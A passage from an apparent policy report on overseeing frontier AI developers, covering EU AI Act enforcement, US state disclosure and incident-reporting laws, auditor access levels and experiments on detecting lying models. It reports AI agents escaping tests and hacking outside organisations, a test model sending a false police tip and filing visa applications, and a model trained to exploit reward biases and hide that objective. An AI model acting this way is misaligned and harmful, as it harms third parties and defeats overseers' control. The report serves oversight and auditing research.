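For a fast-growing company, the maximum fine depends heavily on which year's turnover is used. Under EU competition law, the preceding year is normally the year before the decision. If the Commission does the same here and the developer's turnover grows to €35 billion before the decision, the maximum rises to €1.05 billion for the same conduct. Most fines would presumably be well below the maximum, because the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the company has made.

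The maximum fine for a false or missing answer is the same as for a breach of the safety duties. A frontier developer therefore has far more to lose from ignoring the Commission than from filing a late report with the FTC. The maximum is also much higher than under the rules for AI systems, where misleading the authorities carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, according to Mondaq.

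Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. It can also see the documents behind the findings, with confidential material removed. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine the Commission imposes.

The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct at issue to impose a fine. Each request for information, invitation to a dialogue or other investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. The regulation sets no shorter deadline for finishing a case.

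### The first requests

In May 2026, before it had these powers, the Commission had to negotiate for access to models. OpenAI offered it access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments, but had not obtained access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission's spokesperson avoided the question when a journalist asked whether it had requested access. At that point, the UK's AI Security Institute was the only public body that had tested Mythos directly. Anthropic did offer access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe.

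A company that offers access can choose which model to show, when and to whom. In OpenAI's case, the Commission had not decided which of its departments or agencies would use the model. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, pointed out that complying with requests for information and, where necessary, access would become mandatory in August.

The AI Office sent its first requests before the end of August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but this was a Saturday, so the companies may have received them on another day. In one set, the AI Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies for summaries of their training data and an account of how they complied with copyright law. These companies had neither published such a summary nor taken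 part in informal talks with the AI Office.

The Commission has not named the recipients of the security questions. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that one question was whether companies ran their models in environments from which they could not escape. The question is sensible after the summer's incidents, but it concerns precautions, and a company might honestly describe a test environment as secure because it had not yet discovered the flaw that would let a model out. The FTC's questions to OpenAI in 2023 had a similar weakness.

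Reports disagree about when the Commission began asking about the incidents themselves. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's account of that report, both companies had volunteered documents, and the AI Office sent its requests after judging these insufficient. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, dates the requests to the same day. This is probably a mistake, because Virkkunen gave a speech in Dublin that day about requests the AI Office had already sent, and the subjects she listed were those of the August questions.

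The better evidence suggests that the AI Office sent the specific questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that Virkkunen, while attending Web Summit in Lisbon, told journalists that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions the previous Friday about the incidents. She distinguished these from the earlier requests, which the companies had already answered. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* also reports two requests to each company, which fits August and November. The Commission may have contacted the companies informally in October, but there is little sign of a third formal request.

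The November questions were more precise. The AI Office asked how many incidents had happened, which of them had occurred in Europe and which models had caused them. According to KultureGeek, it also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. As with the FTC's demands, the published descriptions include no question about what training rewarded. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

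Anthropic's experience supports her last point. Faisal reports that the company found its three incidents only by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations in October that its agents might have accessed their systems. Even an honest answer to the Commission's questions could therefore be out of date within weeks. The Commission would do well to ask the companies how they searched for incidents and to require them to report any they find later.

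The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek, though no other report seems to give this date. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission does not appear to have opened proceedings in the days after the report.

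The two accounts are compatible. A request is a way of investigating, but the Commission opens formal proceedings by a separate decision, when it is considering a fine. It can use its powers under Articles 91 to 93, including evaluating a model or demanding changes, before it opens proceedings. Opening proceedings would be politically risky, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

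### Does the Act apply to a model under test?

The companies' best defence may be that the Act did not apply when the agents escaped. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. According to Punto Informatico, some legal experts conclude that the Act covers only models already on the market. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reports doubts among lawyers about how far the Commission's powers extend. The exclusion exists because developers could hardly experiment if every early version of a model had to meet the rules for a finished product.

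Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. But the official said the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

This answer is easier to defend as policy than from the text of the Act. An exclusion for laboratory work should not protect a break-in at another company, but Article 2(8) depends on when and why an activity takes place, and hacking someone does not place a model on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Neither company meant to test its agents on Hugging Face or the other victims.

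Bloomberg's sources suggest a stronger argument, that the companies failed to assess risks properly during their internal research. This argument concerns what the developers did before the escape, so it does not depend on treating the escape as a kind of release. Article 55 also supports it, because the risks that providers must assess include those from developing a model. Some duties clearly begin before release. According to European Commission guidance, for example, a provider must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. The lawyers could reply that Article 2(8) limits the whole Act, including Article 55. The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide which reading is right.

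The dispute may not matter for every incident. Faisal names the models in Anthropic's three cases as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal test model, and describes only the last as unreleased. If either of the other two was already available in the EU when Anthropic tested it, Anthropic could not easily call that pre-release testing. The Commission was therefore right to ask which models were involved, and it also needs to know when each became available in the EU.

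Timing is another problem for the Commission, because its power to impose fines began on 2 August, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on 23 July. EU law generally does not allow retroactive penalties. To fine either company over its risk assessment, the Commission would probably have to show that the failure continued into August, for example because the company kept using an assessment it knew was wrong. Fines for incorrect or misleading answers to the Commission's requests would not raise this problem, because the companies sent all their answers after the power took effect.

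## Requiring regular disclosure and incident reports

The FTC and the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about runaway agents only after those agents had entered other organisations' systems. Disclosure laws require developers to report information even if no official has noticed a problem. The EU, California and New York have passed such laws, and the US federal government required developers to report from October 2023 to January 2025. These laws reveal a fair amount about the data a developer uses but very little about the behaviour it rewards in post-training.

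### What each law requires

The most detailed document is the EU's technical documentation. A provider must write it for each general-purpose model, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request, but does not have to publish it. Annex XI of the AI Act lists the contents, which include the type and origin of the training data, how the provider obtained, selected and filtered it, and the number of data points. The provider must also describe its training methods, its main design choices, the computing power it used and what it designed the model to optimise for. Providers of the most advanced models must also include test results and describe any alignment and fine-tuning.

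The Annex's item on what the model optimises for is the closest any of these laws comes to a question about rewards. The Annex does not mention raters' guidelines, graders' instructions or scored answers, so a provider could probably satisfy the item with a paragraph saying that the model is optimised to give helpful and safe answers.

The EU also requires a public summary of the training data. The Commission's template, issued in July 2025, covers every stage from pre-training to fine-tuning, but the provider gives the amount of data only in broad bands, the highest of which for text is more than 10 trillion tokens (word fragments). The provider names the large public datasets it used, its web crawlers and when they ran, and the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content. The provider gives much less detail about data it licensed. If it continues to train the model,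 it has to update the summary at least every six months.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, has applied since January 2026 to almost anyone who offers generative AI to Californians, not only to frontier developers. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. The law lists 12 items for the summary, including the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so the summary should include post-training examples, but the developer does not have to say what the model learned from them.

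California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address catastrophic risk and require almost nothing about training. Both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, review it every year and publish any important change within 30 days. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a transparency report with its intended uses and a summary of their risk assessments. Every three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, though California lets them propose another reasonable schedule.

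New York's law also creates a register. Kwon and Casper explain that a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and must renew the statement every two years. California has no register, but its law protects employees who report safety concerns, and New York's does not.

| Duty | Who receives it | When | Pre-training | Post-training |
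|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Kept up to date for each model | Data origins, selection, filtering and size; computing | Methods, design choices, what the model optimises for |
| EU training-data summary | Public | At release, then updates | Named datasets and top web domains; size in bands | Same categories of data; nothing on rewards |
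| California AB 2013 | Public | At release and after substantial changes | Twelve items in summary form | Same items for fine-tuning data |
| California SB 53 | Public; Office of Emergency Services | At release, yearly and quarterly | No data mixture | No examples or rewards |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Public; Department of Financial Services | As in California, plus registration | No data mixture | No examples or rewards |
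| US federal duty, 2023–25 | Commerce Department | Ongoing reports | Planned and current training runs; security | Safety-test results and measures taken in response |

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 created the federal duty under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations, how they protected the model weights and how the models performed in safety tests. They also had to report computing systems able to train such models, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ* (2024) described when the duty began. The Commerce Department proposed a quarterly schedule in September 2024 but never completed the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

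The threshold has outlived the order, because SB 53 and RAISE use the same number. Engineers estimate the operations in a pre-training run with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A model with 1 trillion weights, all of them used for every token, would need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens. The developer chooses the number of weights and tokens, so it knows before training starts whether the law will apply. But the number of operations is a poor predictor of how post-training will change a model. SB 53 counts the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold, but a small change in a reward can alter a model's behaviour with little extra computing. A model distilled from a larger one might also fall below the threshold and still be quite capable.

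### Reading a training-data summary

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published with the models in May 2025, contains a short summary of their training data. Anthropic wrote it voluntarily, before the EU and California duties applied. It says the company trained the models on "a proprietary mix of publicly available information on the Internet" up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself. It also says the company removed duplicates and filtered the data with classifiers.

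This disclosure suggests that the models probably know little about events after March 2025. It also shows that contractors and some users contributed data, so a regulator would know to ask for the contractors' instructions and the terms users agreed to. The regulator would also have reason to ask which model wrote the internally generated data, since a fault in that older model could have passed to the new one.

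Readers of Anthropic's system card cannot tell how much of the training data came from each source, which websites or books it included, or what the filters removed. The card says that Anthropic used human feedback and a written set of principles in post-training, but not which answers earned high scores. A researcher who found that Claude flattered its users could not tell from this summary whether the web text, the contractors' examples or the reward caused the flattery.

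AB 2013 would add approximate sizes, dates and a statement on copyright. The EU template would help a newspaper more, because the newspaper could look for its own domain in the list. Finding it there would be much better evidence than a membership inference test, which can easily give the wrong answer when there are near-copies of the same articles. But the provider can leave out the bottom 90% of domains, so a missing domain would prove little. The provider also doesn't have to list individual pages, so the newspaper could not tell which articles the model was trained on.

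### What developers have disclosed so far

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much developers publish. The third edition, from December 2025, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how a company built its model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and the use and effects of their models.

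The fall is probably less bad than it looks, because the researchers added new indicators and scored some companies for the first time. The index also mostly describes disclosure before the new laws took effect. Still, its finding on training data agrees with Islam and Zaman's low scores for open-weight models. Voluntary disclosure has been weakest on the subjects that the EU summary and AB 2013 cover, which is a fair argument for making it compulsory.

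There is little evidence on whether companies comply with the laws. In August the AI Office sent letters to companies that had not published a training-data summary, which at least shows that a regulator can easily spot a missing one. Outsiders cannot check whether companies have filed their quarterly summaries under SB 53, because these are confidential, and there seems to be no systematic study of the filings.

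### Why the Hugging Face breach was not reportable in California

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, and New York's law will allow 72 hours. Both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, California defines critical safety incidents so narrowly that reporting was not mandatory when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

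The definition has four parts:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

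A catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Nobody is known to have died or been injured in the Hugging Face breach, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so only the fourth part could apply. The agents had escaped from a test, but the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception. If OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, a regulator could argue that the exception did not apply. The regulator would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the episode demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could reasonably advise that it had no duty to report.

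California has started to reconsider the definition. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws, two years after vetoing tougher rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) asked for advice on extending the definition to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The resulting report proposes wider incident reporting, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The legislature would have to change the law to adopt this proposal.

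Federal agencies have already published a broader, non-binding definition. On 16 October, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for training and testing agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the means of human oversight or the limits its operator set on the task, whether or not anyone is hurt. The agencies do not treat an action as uninstructed if an attacker caused it, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads.

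The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) argues that near-misses can show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing, while an accident shows only what failed once.

A third approach is the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress that would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Reportable events include the theft of model weights and attempts by a model to evade oversight or resist shutdown. A developer could file a short first report and add details later. The table applies the three definitions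 to four events, with some guesswork where the wording is unclear.

| Event | California SB 53 | Voluntary federal practices | Proposed AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents escape a test and hack another company | Apparently not, unless they deceived the developer and showed a higher catastrophic risk | Yes | Probably |
| A test model submits real visa applications | No | Probably | Doubtful |
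| An outsider steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | No, this is an ordinary cybersecurity incident | Yes |
| An automated grader accidentally scores a model's written reasoning | No | Probably not | Probably not |

The last row matters to a regulator interested in training. All three definitions start from a theft, a dangerous ability or something a model did, so a developer that discovers a flawed reward before it causes trouble would probably not have to report it. The federal practices partly make up for this by calling for a root-cause analysis after an incident, which could reveal the fault in training.

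Reporting deadlines that start when the developer discovers an incident also don't limit how long discovery takes. An Anthropic model sent its false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July, the company detected it in late September and the police heard about it in early October. Hoefer reports that the police criticised the delay of roughly two months. A 15-day deadline from discovery would barely have shortened that delay, even if the tip had been reportable. A law that also required developers to check their test logs within, for example, two weeks would address the longer part of the delay, before the company detected the tip.

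### The Super Intelligence Force's reporting requirement

On 9 October 2026, the White House tried to close the gap by announcing that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. The demand came from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that President Trump had set up that week. (The administration now calls AI "super intelligence".) The group was responding to Anthropic, which had told the State Department a day earlier that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The group said the process was "not optional", according to the statement published by Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power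 over the developers.

The requirement does not seem to have a legal basis. The statement cited no statute and named no penalty. It referred to national security and to a "memorandum of understanding" with the developers, presumably the September accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the accord is voluntary. The accord's four commitments concern internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and an oversight committee, and do not include reporting incidents to the government. One of the executive orders Trump signed on the day of the accord deals with the new terminology and, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), imposes no obligations on private parties.

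As of September, no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), and Congress has not passed one since. A president can at least try to base such a duty on the Defense Production Act, as Biden did in his order. The Force did not mention the Defense Production Act.

Officials' later actions also suggest that the duty did not yet exist. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, they discussed no new laws or rules at the Force's first formal meeting, on 15 October. They assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to design a reporting system. Two days later, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, gave the visa applications as an example of why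 it was considering mandatory reporting.

In November, the Force's officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months to encourage more reporting, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Michael was still working out the reporting procedures with the companies. By early December, the companies had agreed dates for their auditors, internal teams and oversight committees, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), which gives no date for an incident-reporting system.

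A developer would still be unwise to ignore the demand, because of the powers that members of the Force hold in their other jobs. Andrew Ferguson helps to lead the Force, and his agency, the FTC, sent OpenAI and Anthropic its document demands five days after the statement. A small developer that the FTC has never contacted may feel much less pressure.

### Models that never leave the company

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, uses it until September to write code and start training runs, and then releases it. Under SB 53 and RAISE, the public transparency report is due only at release, because both laws define deployment as making a model available to someone else. The public might therefore not know for eight months that the model exists.

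The state would know a little more. The developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, and the developer must review its assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff who use the model, the hours it runs or how much the company relies on its work. A developer could therefore postpone the review by treating the first months of use as research.

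The model would also change during that time. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then modifies daily throughout February, with more training, new tools and different workflows. By March, its abilities may be substantially different, even if no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure under the criteria the company sets. The quarterly summary would come later and would not include the underlying test data.

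The EU's rules are stronger on paper. Developers that have signed its code of practice must update their risk assessments when a model's abilities change materially, such as when it gains new tools, and report serious incidents throughout the model's life. But they owe a detailed report on each model only when they place that model on the market. Until then, the AI Office mainly receives a high-level description of the developer's safety procedures. Kwon and Casper argue that a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a working internal system, which would cover most internal use. The AI Act's preamble gives their reading some support, but no court has tested it.

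New York's register helps to identify developers but doesn't show which models they use internally. A better register would list every internal model above the computing threshold, with the date staff began to rely on it, the systems it can change and each major round of further training. This would be little extra work for a developer, which needs most of the information to manage its own systems. A regulator that saw a model had gained permission to start training runs could ask for the test results without waiting for a release or an accident.

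### Disclosure as a first step

Supporters of starting with disclosure argue that legislators do not yet know enough to write good rules for the models themselves. California took roughly this view. The governor's expert group recommended evidence-based policy that balances transparency, safety and innovation, and SB 53 built on its report. Disclosure costs less than testing or licensing every model and does not delay releases, and a mistake in a reporting form is easier to correct than a mistaken ban. As reports accumulate, Hoefer expects evaluators to use them to decide what to test, insurers to judge which controls reduce risk, and courts to distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones.

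The usual objection to disclosure requirements is that companies choose what to measure. SB 53 requires a summary of the developer's own risk assessment, so a developer that tests less may have less to report. Incident counts have a similar problem, because developers can report only the incidents they find. A careful developer that finds 90% of its 20 incidents reports 18, while a careless one that finds 10% of its 100 incidents reports 10 and looks safer. Regulators who punish high counts would therefore encourage companies to stop looking for incidents. Before comparing companies' figures, regulators should ask how many test runs each company reviewed and by what method.

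Companies also have reasons to leave things out of their reports, because a prosecutor or a plaintiff's lawyer can learn from a candid one exactly what engineers knew and when. Hoefer mentions that the think tank GovAI has recommended finding ways to encourage early and honest reports, and the Force's proposed limits on liability address the same problem. American aviation offers a more careful model. Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for developers could protect prompt reports of near-misses while leaving a company liable for a break-in at someone else's business.

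The objection about measurement is strong, but it mainly supports using more specific forms and outside checks. Even an incomplete public summary gives officials something to ask about, such as the contractors and generated data in Anthropic's summary. Disclosure is weakest when a harm could be large and sudden, because a report 15 days later would do little to help the victims.

Congress may soon decide how much of the state system stays in force. The FRONTIER Act would create federal duties to publish information about frontier models and report safety incidents. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a separate proposal would, for three years, override state laws on how companies build models, including AB 2013. If Congress passed both without requiring a training-data summary, Americans would learn less about what went into a model than they can now, and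 might have to rely on the summaries that developers publish for Europe.

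## How much access an auditor needs to find a problem

An auditor can check a developer's reports against the model and the company's own records only if the company or the law provides access to them. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that an auditor needs more than black-box access, which shows only the model's answers. Later that year, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) made the compatible claim that black-box access is the necessary minimum, because it provides concrete evidence about the system itself and the same methods work whatever the model's internal design.

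More recent experiments suggest that how much access an auditor needs depends on the problem. Access to a model's internal workings helps a great deal in detecting some kinds of deception but adds little to a test for discrimination. An auditor who wants to know how training caused a behaviour probably needs training data and internal records most of all.

### What each level of access can show

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about the model, and the time allowed for the work. It divides model access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Grey-box access lets auditors fine-tune the model on their own data and see some of its internal workings and its output probabilities. A model calculates a probability for every fragment of text that could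 come next, but an ordinary user sees only the fragment it picks. White-box access adds all the activations, as well as gradients, which show how a small change inside the model would affect its output.

The table lists the levels, with the question about training that each can help to answer.

| Access | Category | What it can show about training | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Black-box | Whether the model behaves in a certain way | Why it does so |
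| Output probabilities | Grey-box | Whether the model has probably seen a text, or one much like it | Where the text came from |
| Activations | Grey-box if partial, white-box if full | Whether the model has learned something it does not express | Which examples or rewards taught it |
| Weights | White-box | What a stage of training changed, if the auditor also has an earlier checkpoint | Why the developer's training caused the change |
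| Right to fine-tune | Grey-box, or white-box if the auditor can also set the training goal | Whether safety training removed an ability or only suppressed it | Whether anyone intended the result |
| Training data | Information | Whether the model learned from examples of the behaviour | What reinforcement learning rewarded |
| Internal documents and logs | Information | Which behaviour earned high scores, and what staff knew | Faults that nobody recorded |

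Checkpoints are especially useful for questions about training, and Charnock and colleagues count them as black-box access because the auditor only has to query them. Suppose a model flatters its users. An auditor could give the same prompts to the versions from before and after reinforcement learning. If only the later version flatters, reinforcement learning is the likely cause, although the auditor would not know which reward was responsible.

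Auditors can use output probabilities to answer some narrower questions. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a test of whether a developer used a particular task in reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The auditor needs the probabilities, a way to check the answers, and the model as it was before that stage or a close equivalent. Customers of a closed model usually don't have access to that earlier version.

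Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels:

- Access Level 1 provides black-box access, including checkpoints and versions without safety training, with basic information about the training data.
- Access Level 2 adds output probabilities, fine-tuning, and details of the developer's own test methods.
- Access Level 3 adds white-box access, full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

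Charnock and colleagues match the access levels to the EU code of practice, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term precisely. They read Level 1 as the minimum that would qualify. The code specifies at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier developer that had told outside evaluators more about training data than Level 1 requires. They also knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

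A rule or contract based on Level 3 should separately name reward models, graders' instructions and scored answers. Level 3's lists include filters, contractors and model-written data, but not these records. The omission is understandable, because Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for tests of what a model can do. But an auditor with only Level 3 access could miss a reward like the one that caused OpenAI's goblins.

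Deeper access can partly make up for a short audit, because auditors who can see a model's output probabilities need fewer questions to make a precise estimate. But extra documents help little if nobody has time to read them. Both time and access were limited in the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, METR's three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not question the main model involved.

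### Measuring the value of access

In that November 2026 paper, Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how much an auditor gains from deeper access, more data and more computing power. They trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to carry out three audit tasks. They varied how deeply a probe could access the audited model, how many of the model's responses it could use, and how large the probe was. They ran each combination 64 times.

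A neural network processes its input through a series of layers, and those between the input and output are called hidden layers. The probes first used only the model's answer, then also its raw score or output probabilities, and finally its hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

**Fairness.** The probe had to estimate how differently a model treats two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

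The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that answer yes or no, and gave the probe between four and 100 responses for each estimate. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and when the probe was reasonably large, more responses reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of outputs the auditor can already see.

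The probe had to detect a developer that cheats by returning the model's answer to a different question. For example, if an auditor asks whether a bank's model would lend to a certain applicant, the bank might return the model's answer for a similar applicant with the opposite result. The researchers simulated this kind of cheating with 1,500 small classifiers.

They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

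With only the yes-or-no answers, the probe did no better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.50) however much data or computing power it had, because a "yes" does not show which application produced it. On average, the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. With this added access, more data helped until the probe had about 100 responses per model. An auditor who suspects a developer of substituting answers therefore needs some view of how the model computed them, and asking more questions is no substitute.

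The third task, detecting lies, used four open-weight language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The researchers took conversations from Liars' Bench, an existing collection of labelled conversations, in which a system prompt had told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about simple statements. They gave the probe the question and the reply, but not the system prompt.

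| What the probe had | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 conversations, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 conversations, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 conversations, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The benefit varied by model. With only the text of the replies, AUROC was 0.91 for Google's Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral's model, where access to deeper layers continued to help. A rule based on trials of one model could therefore set the wrong level of access for another.

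The researchers then tried the same probes on other kinds of lies. In some conversations, the model denied knowing an answer because the user had said they meant harm. In others, it gave a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions, or contradicted its established description of itself. With full access and maximum data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. For answers changed under pressure, it fell to 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral's model, no better than chance. More data usually made the probes slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar lies, and deeper access also made them worse at detecting some kinds.

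Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may partly have learned to detect signs of an instruction to lie. A frontier model that deceived its developer would probably do so without such an instruction, so an auditor should not treat a detector's good score on known lies as evidence that it would catch that deception.

Even a score of 0.98 would produce many false alarms if lies were rare. A detector with that score might catch 93% of lies and wrongly flag 7% of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies were lies, it would flag 93 lies and 693 honest replies, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. The detector would help an auditor choose which conversations to read, but it could not prove that the model had lied.

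The study is also limited because its first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, and nobody has repeated the lie-detection task on a closed frontier model. Some of the published comparisons show the best of the 64 runs, which a working auditor could not identify in advance. But a better detector might achieve more with the same access. The differences between tasks are more reliable than the exact figures, and they support the researchers' recommendation that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit.

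### The search for a hidden objective

The best-known evidence on access to training data, which Goyal and colleagues did not test, comes from an auditing game that Anthropic researchers ran in 2025. In an auditing game, one team deliberately trains a fault into a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is.

The researchers trained the model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which led it, for example, to recommend bottled water too often. They also trained it to deny having this objective. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which uses a Llama version of the model, points out that the biases were fictional, so an outside reviewer could not recognise them from the answers alone. A recommendation to drink bottled water looks harmless unless the reader knows that the model was trained to treat it as a way to earn a higher score.

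Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only question the model through an interface. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, attributes the teams' success largely to the samples of training data.

That explanation is plausible, but the game could not prove it, because the losing team lacked both the weights and the data. Only one team was in that position, so skill or luck could also have affected the result. The data were also unusually helpful. The researchers had taught the model about the biases through documents that described them, so an auditor could find the answer by searching for the right words. A real fault in a reward may leave no such description, only thousands of scored answers that the auditor has to compare.

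Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, as described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, using conversation, training-data search and tools for examining activations. The search and the activation tools were both key to winning. Single agents tended to fixate on an early theory, and the success rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings. Human auditors could do the same by having several people investigate separately before comparing notes. The 42% may be too optimistic because Anthropic had developed the agents on the game it used to test them.

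### Newer experiments with planted faults

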